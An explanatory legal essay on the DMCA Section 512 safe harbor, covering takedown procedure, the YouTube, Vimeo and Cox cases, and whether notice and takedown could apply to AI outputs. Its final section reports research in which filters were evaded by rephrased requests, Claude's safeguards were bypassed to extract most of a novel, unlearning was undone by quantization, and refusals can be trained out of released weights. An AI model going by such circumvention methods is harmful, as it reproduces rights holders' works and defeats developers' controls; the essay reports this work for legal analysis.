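# The DMCA Section 512 Safe Harbor as a Model for AI Liability Protection

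## How Section 512 exchanges immunity for compliance

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), protects online services from having to pay damages when their users infringe copyright, provided the services meet certain conditions. This kind of conditional protection is called a safe harbor. The best-known condition is notice and takedown, which requires a website that wants the protection to remove material when a copyright owner sends a proper complaint. Other countries have since adopted versions of the procedure, and platforms use it as a template for complaints about trademarks and abusive speech, according to Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). Section 512 is now also a candidate model in debates over whether companies that train AI models should have some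 immunity from lawsuits and what they should have to do to earn it.

### What a service risks without the safe harbor

Someone who uploads a film without permission is a direct infringer, and not knowing the law is no defense. The copyright owner can also sue parties that did none of the copying, under two forms of secondary liability. Contributory liability applies to a party that intentionally helps or encourages someone else's infringement. Vicarious liability applies to a party that profits directly from an infringement it had the right and ability to stop. A video site whose users post films might face both claims.

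This is frightening because the sums are so large. A copyright owner can seek statutory damages without proving any loss. Section 504 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17* (2025), sets the range at $750 to $30,000 for each work, and a court may award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. A site whose users shared 1,000 songs could therefore face an award of $750,000 to $30 million, or as much as $150 million for willful infringement. When Congress enacted Section 512 in 1998, the range was $500 to $20,000, with a ceiling of $100,000 for willful infringement, according to the amendment history on GovInfo, the federal government's publication site. Congress raised all three figures the following year.

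Before Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, copyright owners wanted the law to treat internet companies like publishers, who are liable for what they print. The companies replied that nobody could read millions of posts the way a magazine editor reads every page before publication. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020) describes a compromise in which services got legal certainty, so that their users' conduct would not ruin them, and owners got a fast way to deal with infringement without going to court. Urban and colleagues recount that Senator John Ashcroft added the users' right of reply at the last minute.

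### The conditions

The statute, in GovInfo's *Title 17*, protects four activities separately: carrying data across a network (subsection (a)), caching temporary copies so that pages load faster (b), hosting material that users store (c), and pointing to material through search engines and directories (d). A business that may claim any of these protections is a "service provider." A company must qualify for each protection separately, so it can qualify for its search engine but not for its video site. An internet access company has no duty to take anything down, because the data only passes through its network. A search engine must remove a link when it receives notice. The full procedure of notice, removal and reply applies only to hosting.

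Before any dispute arises, a host must designate an agent to receive complaints, post the agent's contact details on its site and file them with the Copyright Office, which keeps a public directory. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances," tell its users about the policy and reasonably implement it. Congress did not define the circumstances or the number of offenses, so hosts have had to guess. One provider told Urban and colleagues that the only safe reading was the literal one, so it suspended posting rights at the second notice. Most others count "strikes" and allow more of them.

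The host must also accommodate "standard technical measures," which copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. A tool meets this narrow definition only if it was developed under a broad consensus of owners and providers in an open, multi-industry process, is available to anyone on reasonable terms, and imposes no substantial cost on providers. A filter that one company builds therefore does not become compulsory for other companies just because it works well.

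The other conditions concern particular material. The host must not actually know that the material is infringing. It also must not have red-flag knowledge, which is awareness of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. A host that acquires either kind of knowledge keeps its protection if it then removes the material "expeditiously," a term for which Congress set no fixed deadline. The host must not receive a financial benefit directly attributable to infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. When it receives a proper takedown notice, it must expeditiously remove the material or disable access to it.

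In return, the host is not liable for damages, costs, attorneys' fees, or any other monetary payment. Courts can still issue injunctions, but only limited kinds, such as an order to block particular material or close a particular subscriber's account.

Under subsection (m), providers can keep the protection without monitoring their services or looking for infringement, beyond what a standard technical measure involves. Copyright owners must therefore find infringing copies themselves. Under subsection (l), failing to qualify is not evidence that a provider is liable. A host that forgets to register an agent loses the safe harbor, but the owner must still prove the host liable, and the host keeps every other defense. Compliance with Section 512 is therefore optional, and its value to a provider depends on how much liability the provider would otherwise face. The Supreme Court reduced that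 liability in its 2026 decision in Cox v. Sony.

### One takedown from start to finish

Suppose that on Monday, March 2, 2026, a user posts a three-minute video in which she talks over a clip from a recent film. The studio finds it and on Monday, March 9, sends a takedown notice to the host's agent. To be effective the notice needs substantially all of the following:

- the signature of someone authorized to act for the owner
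- the title of the film, or some other identification of the work
- the address of the video, or enough information for the host to find it
- contact details for the sender
- a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner

If the notice falls well short of this list, a court will not treat it as having given the host knowledge. However, if the notice identifies the film, the video and the sender but lacks one of the formal statements, the host must make some effort to get a proper notice before it can ignore the complaint.

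This notice is complete, so on Tuesday, March 10, the host removes the video and tells the user. She believes her commentary makes the clip fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. On Monday, March 16, she sends a counter-notice, a formal reply stating that the host removed the material by mistake. In it she must identify the video and where it appeared, swear under penalty of perjury to her good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give her name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the studio.

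The host must then restore the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, which here means between Monday, March 30, and Friday, April 3. If the studio sues the user and notifies the host before then, the video stays down. Otherwise it returns after about three weeks offline, without review by a judge or any other neutral person. Even if the user had replied within an hour on March 10, the wait would have been at least two weeks.

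### Why hosts remove first

If the host removes the video in good faith on March 9, subsection (g) shields it from claims over the removal, even if the video turns out to be lawful, as long as the host notifies the user and honors a counter-notice. If it leaves the video up, it gives up the safe harbor for that video and risks a lawsuit. Even if the host thinks there is only a 1% chance that the studio will sue, win and collect $30,000, the expected cost is $300 before legal fees, while one short video probably earns the host a few cents.

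Urban and colleagues confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen service providers and notice senders. Most providers reported taking material down even when they doubted the claim, and four had a takedown rate of 100%. One provider that sent borderline cases to a review board called each refusal "betting the company." Still, most providers in the study received few notices and had people read them, and some asked senders to withdraw weak claims. They did this at their own risk, largely out of loyalty to their users.

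Users rarely sent counter-notices, which are meant to correct mistaken takedowns. Only one respondent reported seeing more than a handful in a year, and many, including large services, had seen none. Providers thought that users were afraid of a studio's lawyers or unwilling to give their home address to the person complaining about them. The wait of 10 business days also makes the right nearly useless for a campaign advertisement in the last weeks before an election.

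Under subsection (f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" in a notice that material is infringing is liable for the resulting damages, including attorneys' fees. The word "knowingly" makes this liability hard to establish. In Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that a sender needs only a subjective good-faith belief, even an unreasonable one. In Lenz v. Universal, the court later held that senders must consider fair use before sending a notice, but it left the subjective test in place.

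A case from Waltham, Massachusetts, shows how little a copyright holder has to consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists, posted excerpts from the public access station's recordings of city meetings. In September 2023 the station sent YouTube three notices covering 15 videos. YouTube removed the videos and temporarily disabled the channel days before a local election, as the group's lawyers recount in Gedlu's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026). The group sued under subsection (f) and lost in August 2026. The person who vetted the clips for the station had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use, and concluded that unedited excerpts did not qualify. The judge acknowledged that this analysis "may have been deficient" but ruled that making one was enough. The lawyers plan to appeal.

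The law professor Eric Goldman, who has followed these suits for years, treats the ruling as typical. His *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* also lists exceptions, including a 2025 win against a bookseller who had filed a false counter-notice. The court rejected his claim of good faith and found him willfully blind, meaning that he deliberately avoided confirming a fact he believed was probably true. But even a winner recovers only the losses it can prove, which for a volunteer news channel may be close to nothing. An owner suing over infringement can seek statutory damages instead. The perjury clause adds little, since in a takedown notice it covers only the sender's authority to act for the owner. A user who files a counter-notice has to swear that she believes the removal was a mistake.

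### How often notices are wrong

Examples of false notices are easy to find. The technology policy blog Techdirt reported in *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) that somebody used one against a news story about a search-marketing firm in April 2026, and the story briefly disappeared. Waugh (2026) reported in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that Google was removing thousands of articles from its search results over spurious requests. Repeat-infringer policies make false notices more harmful, because enough of them can get a rival's whole account shut down. A lawsuit in Florida alleges that a publisher of dog photo books hired a contractor to do this to a competitor on Meta's platforms. According to the complaint, described by Van der Sar in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*, the contractor later offered to withdraw the strikes if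 the competitor would take its pages down for 30 hours, so that he could get paid.

Anecdotes like these cannot show how common the problem is. The best attempt to measure it is still the quantitative part of the Urban study, although its data are now 13 years old. The researchers took all 108,331,663 requests from May to October 2013 in the Lumen archive, a public collection of takedown notices, and drew a random sample of 1,826. (One notice can contain many requests.) A team of law students then compared each sampled request with the material it targeted, where that was still online.

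In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly did not match the work in question. Scaled up, that is about 4.5 million requests, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and another for the television series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. In 28.4%, there was some clear question about the request's validity. Most often the request failed to identify the work or the location properly (15.4%), and 7.3% involved a possible fair use.

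The 28.4% figure counts requests that the researchers thought a person should have reviewed, not requests they found invalid. In 26% of cases the material was already gone, and the researchers assumed the request was sound unless something else counted against it, which lowered the count. Because 99.8% of all the requests in the archive concerned Google Web Search, the numbers describe automated complaints about search links and cannot be applied to hosts. More than two-thirds of the sampled requests were aimed at file-sharing and file-search sites, which supports the big copyright owners' account of whom they target. Google paid for part of the work, though the researchers report that no funder saw the results before publication.

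In a second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, 70% raised serious questions, a far higher rate than in the first. But one person sent 53% of the requests, all of them probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the rate is about 36%, which is still high. The senders in this sample were mostly individuals and small businesses writing their own complaints, so automation cannot be the only cause of questionable requests.

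Urban and colleagues proposed requiring senders to swear to the substance of their claims, dropping the 10-day wait, making it easier to win damages for bogus notices, and reforming statutory damages, so that hosts would have less reason to fear rejecting takedown notices.

### The owners' opposite complaint

Copyright owners think the same procedure requires too much of them. The studio in the example got one video removed from one address. If another user posts the identical clip the next morning, the studio has to find it and send another notice, because the host has no general duty to look for it. Owners call this whack-a-mole. The Association of American Publishers has complained that the burden on creative industries is unfair, and the Copyright Alliance, which represents owners, wants service providers to do more. The burden may be worse for an independent photographer with no staff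 to send notices than for a studio. Owners also object to how counter-notices work. One told Urban and colleagues that it had sent nearly 9,000 notices to Google and received seven replies in two years, five of them from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew it would never sue them in their own countries.

The Copyright Office largely sided with copyright owners. After a multi-year inquiry that included public roundtables, nine empirical studies and tens of thousands of written responses, it concluded in its 2020 report that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew." On its *Section 512 Study* page, the Office recommends no wholesale changes but lists areas for Congress to fine-tune, including repeat-infringer policies, the knowledge standards and how specific a notice must be.

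Part of the reasoning behind that conclusion is weak. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Weighs in on "Unbalanced" DMCA Safe Harbor System* includes the Office's argument that the law seemed to be missing some of its aims because one of the two groups whose interests Congress had balanced was almost uniformly dissatisfied. But a party to a bargain may be unhappy simply because it wanted more. Techdirt's *Does The US Copyright Office Not Know That Copyright Policy's Main Stakeholders Are The Public?* (2020) objected to the inference, and also to a two-sided balance that left out the public. The persistence of infringement, with owners sending millions of notices a day, is better evidence for the Office's view.

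Both complaints can be true. The procedure depends on copyright owners to find infringing copies, so pirated films can stay up, and it gives hosts little reason to question owners' notices, so lawful videos can come down.

### The contrast with Section 230

People often confuse Section 512 with Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posted. It covers most claims over user content, such as defamation, and has no takedown condition, so a platform that receives a complaint about a false accusation can leave the post up and remain immune. Congress excluded federal criminal law and intellectual property from Section 230, so copyright needed a separate safe harbor.

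Suppose the user in the example had also accused the film's director of fraud. The director could sue her, but his complaint to the host would not have obliged it to act. When the studio complained about a clip in the same video, the video went offline for three weeks.

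## What providers must know, and what the immunity is worth

A host that knows a video is infringing must remove it to keep the safe harbor, even if nobody has sent a notice. Every large host knows that some of its users infringe, so the value of the protection depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. Courts addressed much of that question in a lawsuit against YouTube.

### The case against YouTube

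In March 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube, a two-year-old company that Google had bought four months earlier for $1.65 billion. Other copyright owners, including English football's Premier League, brought a parallel suit. Together the plaintiffs sought more than $1 billion over about 79,000 clips that users had posted between 2005 and 2008, according to CDAS's *YouTube Stays Safe under DMCA "Safe Harbor"*. By the time a judge first ruled, in 2010, YouTube had removed all of the clips, mostly in response to takedown notices. The dispute was about damages for the period before the clips were removed.

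Some of the evidence described in the Second Circuit's opinion in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012) was embarrassing for YouTube. Its employees had surveyed the site and estimated that 75–80% of all streams contained copyrighted material. But copyrighted material can be posted legally, as when a studio uploads its own trailer or someone uploads a home video. A more telling estimate, attributed to Google's adviser Credit Suisse, was that over 60% of YouTube's content was "premium" copyrighted material and only 10% of that was there with permission. If that was right, more than half of the site was professional work that users had no license to post.

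The founders also wrote to each other about individual videos. In July 2005 Chad Hurley wanted to reject some Bud Light commercials, and Steve Chen asked to leave them up because "another week or two can't hurt." Jawed Karim put all 28 back. A month later Chen predicted that the worst CNN would do about a clip of the space shuttle was send a legal letter, after which YouTube would take the clip down. Karim agreed: "we can remove it once we're bigger and better known."

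### What counts as knowledge

The owners argued that a company so well informed about infringement on its site had to act. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, disagreed. A host can remove only material it can identify, so the court held that both actual and red-flag knowledge must concern specific items. Otherwise, a host with only a general awareness of piracy would have a vague duty to take reasonable steps, which Congress did not impose.

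The owners objected that this made red-flag knowledge pointless, since anyone aware of a specific infringement already has actual knowledge of it. The court answered that actual knowledge is subjective and red-flag knowledge is partly objective. An employee has actual knowledge if he believes that the clip infringes. He has red-flag knowledge if the facts he knows would make the infringement obvious to a reasonable person, whatever he concludes himself. For example, an employee who watches a new film plainly recorded in a cinema, with the heads of the audience in the frame, has red-flag knowledge even if piracy never occurred to him.

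The statute does not mention willful blindness. The court held that subsection (m), which frees hosts from having to monitor for infringement, limits the doctrine but does not abolish it. A court can therefore still treat a host that was willfully blind to a specific infringement as having known about it.

The parties also disagreed about the rule that a host must not profit directly from infringement that it has the "right and ability to control." The owners wanted the ordinary vicarious liability test, which treats the power to block a user as evidence of control. But the safe harbor requires hosts to remove material, so under that test, meeting this requirement would count as evidence that a host had failed the control condition. YouTube argued that a host can control only the items it knows about, which would have made the control condition redundant. The court rejected both readings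 and required "something more" than the power to remove material. Its two possible examples were a company that dictated the layout and content of its users' websites and one that induced its users to infringe.

### Three emails

Suppose that the owners in a lawsuit like Viacom's obtain three emails written by employees of a video host.

A message saying "most of this site is pirated" does little to put the host's Section 512 safe harbor at risk. It doesn't identify any material the host could remove, and a general belief that the site is mostly pirated is not knowledge of any specific infringement at issue in the suit.

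The email "This clip looks like last night's match" is more dangerous for the host because it concerns one clip. If the writer believed the clip was pirated, the host had actual knowledge. If she had no view, the court would ask whether what she saw made infringement obvious. Infringement is much more obvious in a complete broadcast with the network's logo than in twenty seconds of a goal under a fan's commentary, which might be fair use. In the real case, a Google executive had asked colleagues to take down "clearly infringing, official broadcast footage" of top English clubs, and the Second Circuit thought a jury might find knowledge based on emails like this.

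The instruction "Do not look into that account" is the hardest to judge. A host has no duty to investigate, so it can usually tell its staff not to. The order becomes willful blindness if the person giving it thought that particular videos in the account were probably infringing and did not want to find out. If a colleague had just reported a specific film in the account, that would suggest willful blindness. If the account held 400 assorted videos and nobody had singled any out, the order would probably not count as willful blindness, judging by the outcome of the YouTube case.

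### How the YouTube case ended

The Second Circuit sent the case back because the founders' emails might show knowledge of particular clips in the suit. Judge Louis Stanton then asked the parties to report, clip by clip, what YouTube had known. YouTube listed 63,060 clips and challenged Viacom to show what it had known about each. Viacom conceded that neither side had the evidence, but argued that YouTube should therefore lose, since a party that relies on a defense normally has to prove it. In the Southern District of New York's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2013), Stanton called the argument "extravagant" because Congress had put the burden of identifying infringements on the owners. He thought the system workable because when Viacom sent notices for some 100,000 videos in 2007, YouTube removed them by the next business day.

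The claim of willful blindness failed for a similar reason. Karim had reported in March 2006 that clips of well-known shows, including *South Park*, were still on the site, but he did not say which clips he had seen. The plaintiffs counted more than 450 clips he could have meant, and subsection (m) excused YouTube from reviewing them.

As evidence of control, Viacom pointed out that YouTube had switched off the feature that let users flag infringement and had reserved its fingerprinting software, which automatically blocks copies of known works, for owners who signed licensing deals. Stanton held that a host may decide for business reasons how much to monitor, and that even a host that welcomes infringement keeps the safe harbor unless it influences or takes part in the infringement. YouTube won on every issue, and the parties settled in 2014, according to the Mass Law Blog's *Second Circuit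 Revisits DMCA "Red Flag" Safe Harbor, Building on YouTube Legacy* (2025).

These rules give a host some reason to stay ignorant, because staff who watch users' videos may learn things that oblige the company to act.

### When employees have watched the video

Employees of Vimeo, a smaller video site, watched users' videos, commented on them, and featured their favorites on a "Staff Picks" channel. Record companies affiliated with EMI sued in 2009, and the appeal concerned 281 videos that contained their music and that Vimeo employees had interacted with. Vimeo conceded for the purposes of the ruling that all 281 infringed. The Second Circuit still ruled in Vimeo's favor in *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025).

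The court held that the labels had to prove that Vimeo's employees knew facts making it obvious that the video contained copyrighted music, that the user had no license for it, and that the use was not fair use. These things had to be obvious to an ordinary person with no special knowledge of music or copyright, unless the labels proved that the employee had such knowledge. Vimeo's employees knew that the music was copyrighted. But they had no easy way to tell whether a user had a license, since some users said that EMI had given them permission, and Vimeo itself had sold licenses for other labels' music since 2011. Whether a use was fair would hardly be obvious to an untrained moderator, since even professors disagree about it. The court pointed to the Supreme Court's recent case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the singer Prince, in which more than 40 professors had argued for fair use and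 about 18 against.

The email about last night's match is therefore much less dangerous than it first seemed. The owner would also have to show that the email's writer knew facts that made it obvious the uploader had no license and no claim of fair use. That is still possible in some cases. The court recalled an earlier case in which a music service knew that nobody had legally distributed Beatles songs online, so any Beatles file on its servers could be a red flag. But for an ordinary pop song in the background of a video, probably only a takedown notice would be enough. Eric Goldman, in *512(c) Helps Vimeo Defeat the Record Labels. It Only Took 15 Years*, complains that the opinion does not clear up the confusion over red flags and may add to it.

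The labels also lost on control. The court required "substantial influence" over what users post. Vimeo had 74 employees in 2012, when users were uploading 43,000 videos a day. It picked a few favorites and banned some categories, such as pornography and recordings of video games, but this fell far short of the court's standard.

The court did not decide the labels' most promising argument, that a company that encourages infringement should forfeit the safe harbor. Vimeo had encouraged its users to make "lip dubs," in which people mime to songs, and had run a channel and a contest for them. The court saw "force" in the argument but found that the labels had given it up on appeal. In September 2025 the Second Circuit refused to reopen the issue.

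Copyright owners therefore find it very hard to disqualify a host that responds to notices. But the host can still face a long lawsuit. Congress passed the law to give companies like Vimeo some certainty, yet Vimeo had to litigate for 15 years to benefit from it.

### How Cox lost its safe harbor

Most of this does not apply to an internet access company, because its safe harbor has no knowledge test. The company must still adopt and reasonably implement a repeat-infringer policy, which Cox Communications, then with about 4.5 million subscribers, failed to do.

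The Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018) describes Cox's thirteen-strike policy. Cox ignored the first notice about a subscriber and answered the next six with warning emails. After that it suspended service, but subscribers could restore it by clicking an acknowledgement or, later, by listening to a technician's warning. Cox considered closing an account only at the thirteenth notice, and never closed one automatically. It counted no more than one notice per subscriber per day, capped the number it accepted daily from any one sender, and reset each subscriber's count every six months.

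The music publisher BMG had hired Rightscorp to find people sharing its songs. Rightscorp's notices included an offer to settle for $20 or $30, which it wanted Cox to forward to the subscriber. Cox refused to process notices containing such offers, and in the fall of 2011 it began deleting Rightscorp's emails unread. Rightscorp later sent millions of notices for BMG, none of which Cox looked at.

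When BMG sued in 2014, Cox argued that "repeat infringers" are people whom a court has found liable more than once. Under that reading, an internet provider would rarely have to disconnect anyone. The Fourth Circuit held that a repeat infringer is someone who infringes more than once, and noted that the congressional committees wanted such people to face a "realistic threat" of losing access. According to Loeb & Loeb's *BMG Rights Management v. Cox Communications* (2018), the court held that Cox was outside the safe harbor because it had not reasonably implemented even its own policy.

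The same decision threw out the $25 million a jury had awarded to BMG. The trial judge had told jurors they could find Cox liable if it "should have known" of the infringement, and the Fourth Circuit held that negligence was not enough.

### The billion-dollar verdict and its reversal

Sony Music and other labels sued Cox in 2018. The BMG decision had already ruled out the safe harbor for the period in question, so Cox had to defend itself on the merits. The Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) records that the labels' agent had sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. In that time Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for willfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded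 $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 per work.

In 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected the finding of vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. Cox charged a flat monthly fee, so it earned the same whether or not a subscriber pirated music. The court upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept supplying internet access to people it knew would infringe, and ordered a new assessment of damages. The Supreme Court agreed to hear only the question of contributory liability.

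On March 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, as the file-sharing companies in the 2005 Grokster case did when they marketed their software as a tool for piracy, or that it tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. The Court held in 1984 that Sony's Betamax video recorder had such a use, since people could lawfully record a program to watch later, and internet access clearly has one too. A provider is no longer contributorily liable just for knowing that certain customers infringe and doing too little about it.

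The labels had warned that this would leave the safe harbor without a purpose. They argued that Congress would not have offered internet access providers immunity for disconnecting repeat infringers unless it thought they could be liable for failing to disconnect them. Thomas answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses" and imposes no liability of its own. He relied on subsection (l), which preserves a provider's other defenses.

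### Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She would have kept open the possibility of liability for aiding and abetting, but would still have cleared Cox because a notice identifies only an internet connection. Cox cannot tell from it who in the household, or which neighbor with the password, used the connection to infringe.

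Sotomayor argued that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence." Under that rule, an access company could safely sell a connection to a customer who says a more scrupulous competitor cut him off after years of piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would do nothing in future under such a rule. Sotomayor granted in a footnote that an access company could still be liable for promoting its service as friendly to infringement or designing it for infringement. But such a company could not use the safe harbor, because it would not be reasonably implementing a policy against infringement. On her account, the only access companies that still need the safe harbor are therefore ones that cannot qualify for it.

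Thomas's reading of the text is sound, but it does not answer this objection, because a valid defense can still be worthless to someone who cannot be successfully sued. The majority's best support is the legislative history quoted in the Viacom opinion. The Senate committee wrote in 1998 that it had chosen to leave the law of secondary liability "in its evolving state" and to add safe harbors on top. Congress was in effect offering insurance against a risk whose size it did not know, and the Court has now decided that the risk is small for access companies.

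### Why hosts still need it

Hosts do more with users' files than access companies, which only carry data. YouTube copies each video, converts it to other formats and plays it to the public, and Viacom accused it of direct as well as secondary infringement. Cox v. Sony concerned only contributory liability, so copyright owners can still bring direct and vicarious claims. The Second Circuit held in Viacom that the safe harbor, where it applies, bars every claim for money, including direct and vicarious ones.

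Vicarious liability is probably the greater worry, because a copyright owner can prove it without showing that the host knew of the infringement. Cox avoided it because it charged a flat fee. That argument might help a site funded by subscriptions, but it would not obviously help one that earns advertising money each time somebody watches a pirated clip. The power to block users is evidence of control in a vicarious claim but is not enough to disqualify a host from the safe harbor, so a host could be vicariously liable under the ordinary rules and still be immune under Section 512. Nobody can say how often such claims would succeed, but a large host would be taking a considerable risk if it abandoned a working takedown system.

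### Immunity is worth what it protects against

A conditional immunity induces companies to comply only to the extent that they face a real threat of liability without it. Suppose an internet access company spends $5 million a year on a serious repeat-infringer policy, including staff and lost fees from the subscribers it disconnects. If going without the safe harbor meant a 2% chance each year of a $1 billion award, the expected annual loss would be $20 million and the policy would be worth having. If a court ruling cut that chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would fall to $100,000 and the policy would cost fifty times what it saved, even though the safe harbor's conditions had not changed. AI developers' incentive to meet the conditions of an immunity would likewise depend on what they could lose in court without it.

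The company also has to take the threat seriously. Cox ran its thirteen-strike policy while it faced enough liability for a $1 billion verdict, so the offer of immunity was not enough to make it comply. But companies sometimes do more than the law requires because it suits them, as YouTube did when it offered its filters to copyright owners who signed licensing deals. Some internet access companies may likewise keep disconnecting infringers for their own reasons.

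The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), published two weeks after the decision, suggests that Congress could use its oversight powers to learn whether providers stop complying. If they do, according to the report, Congress could write a broader standard of secondary liability into the Copyright Act, which would make the safe harbor valuable again, or change providers' incentives to comply in some other way. It could also make some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory, so that providers would have to meet them whether or not they needed the immunity.

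## Whether notice and takedown can work for AI outputs

Notice and takedown requires someone to identify the offending material, which people can do for some of the harm that AI systems cause. A novelist can save a chatbot's answer that reproduces her first chapter, and a man can take a screenshot of an answer that falsely says he has a criminal record. It is less clear what the company should do after receiving the complaint.

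### Does Section 512 already cover AI services?

Section 512 probably doesn't protect most of what generative AI services do. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) examines the section's four protections and concludes that each mostly fails to cover generative AI. The protections for carrying and caching data are for companies that pass material along unchanged, whereas a generative model is useful because it changes and combines material. The search protection covers links to infringing material elsewhere, but a model that outputs a song lyric supplies the lyric itself. A chatbot that searches the web and links to a pirated copy might still be protected for that link.

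The hosting protection comes closest to covering AI outputs. It applies to infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user," and courts have let hosts such as YouTube convert users' files without losing it. But a developer chooses its training data before it has any users, and someone who asks for a picture has not uploaded one. A developer could argue that the user's prompt directs it to make and store the picture. Lee and colleagues doubt this, because asking for an output is arguably different from uploading something for other people to see. The copyright owner would also object mainly to the making of the picture, which happens before any storage.

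One early ruling supports the same conclusion. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li et al., 2023) cites a suit by the retailer Williams-Sonoma against Amazon, whose algorithms had selected copyrighted material to show on its site. The judge refused to dismiss the case because he was not convinced that users had directed the storage. The decision does not bind other courts. But Amazon's algorithms were choosing existing material, so a model that generates new material seems even further from the statute's wording.

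A developer that got past this obstacle would still have to meet the control condition. Vimeo kept its safe harbor because its staff had little influence over what users posted. An AI developer trains the model, writes its standing instructions and decides which requests it should refuse. That looks much more like the "substantial influence" that Vimeo lacked.

Section 512 fits better where users upload the material. If someone makes a picture with one company's model and posts it on another company's photo site, the photo site is an ordinary host. Henderson and colleagues think a website where users share whole models could also have a good claim to protection, since it neither creates nor selects them. Lee and colleagues see a possible exception for data that customers upload to customize a model.

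### A notice about future outputs

The studio in the earlier example named one video at one address, so the host could open the page, compare the video with the film and remove it. The novelist has no comparable item to identify. If the developer deletes the answer she saved, the next person to ask for her first chapter may still get it, perhaps with a few words changed or in Spanish. The developer also can't find the chapter inside the model and delete it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and spreads the chapter's influence over many that the model also uses for other text.

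A useful notice would therefore have to name the novel and ask the developer to prevent any output substantially similar to it. Lee and colleagues expect that some owners would submit whole catalogs, as they already do for YouTube's filter. They also think courts may gradually move towards such a system even though Section 512 does not apply, because two decades of cases have shaped judges' ideas of how a responsible online company behaves.

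An arrangement similar to notice and takedown already exists by agreement. Music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over song lyrics, and in January 2025 a federal judge in California approved a partial settlement of their request for an injunction. Anthropic agreed to keep its safeguards against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and to apply them to new models. If the publishers report that the safeguards are failing, Anthropic must investigate and explain what it will do. Lyrics are an easier case than AI outputs in general, because the publishers can supply the exact words they want blocked.

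### Filtering, retraining and unlearning

Filtering is the quickest response. Without changing the model, the developer adds software that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. A filter for exact copies is fairly simple to build but also simple to evade. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offered a filter that compared about 150 characters of code with public code, and Lee and colleagues noted that a match of 149 characters would not trigger it. Henderson and colleagues described experiments in which users evaded exact-match filters by asking for the text in a slightly different style. A filter that looks for similar meaning catches more, but it will also block some parodies and reviews that the law may permit.

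Later evidence suggests that companies had trouble blocking even exact copies. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract famous books from four commercial models. By asking the models to continue the text, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking, and all four models are now old. Even so, long passages from such a well-known book should be among the easiest material for a filter to recognize.

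The developer could instead delete the novel from its training data and retrain the model. Deleting a known file from a dataset is easy, and according to Lee and colleagues, retraining is the safest way to remove its influence. But training a large model can take months and cost millions of dollars, so nobody could do it for each notice. By contrast, YouTube removed virtually all the videos in Viacom's 2007 mass complaint by the next business day. A developer could collect notices and leave the works they list out of its next model, which would help later users but not anyone harmed in the meantime. The new model might still learn long passages of those works from quotations and unauthorized copies elsewhere in the data.

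Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the effect of retraining without the cost. The developer adjusts the existing model to make the unwanted text less likely while trying to preserve its other abilities. It is hard to know whether the text is gone. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested models after unlearning, and again after compressing them by rounding their parameters, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. With methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge remained before compression and 83% afterwards. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding largely undid it. A company that runs its own model can test for this before relying on unlearning, but it would still want a filter.

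None of these methods works once the developer has released a model's weights. Anyone can download the weights, run them without the developer's filters and train away any built-in refusals. A website that hosts the file can take it down, but people who have already downloaded it can keep and share their copies. Lee and colleagues describe two ways a court could respond. It could excuse the developer because the model has many lawful uses, an approach that Cox v. Sony makes more likely for claims of contributory liability. Or it could hold that a developer who chose to mix infringing material into a model cannot use the difficulty of removing it as a defense. Under the second rule, releasing the weights of a model trained on unlicensed books would be very risky.

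### Volokh's notice-and-blocking

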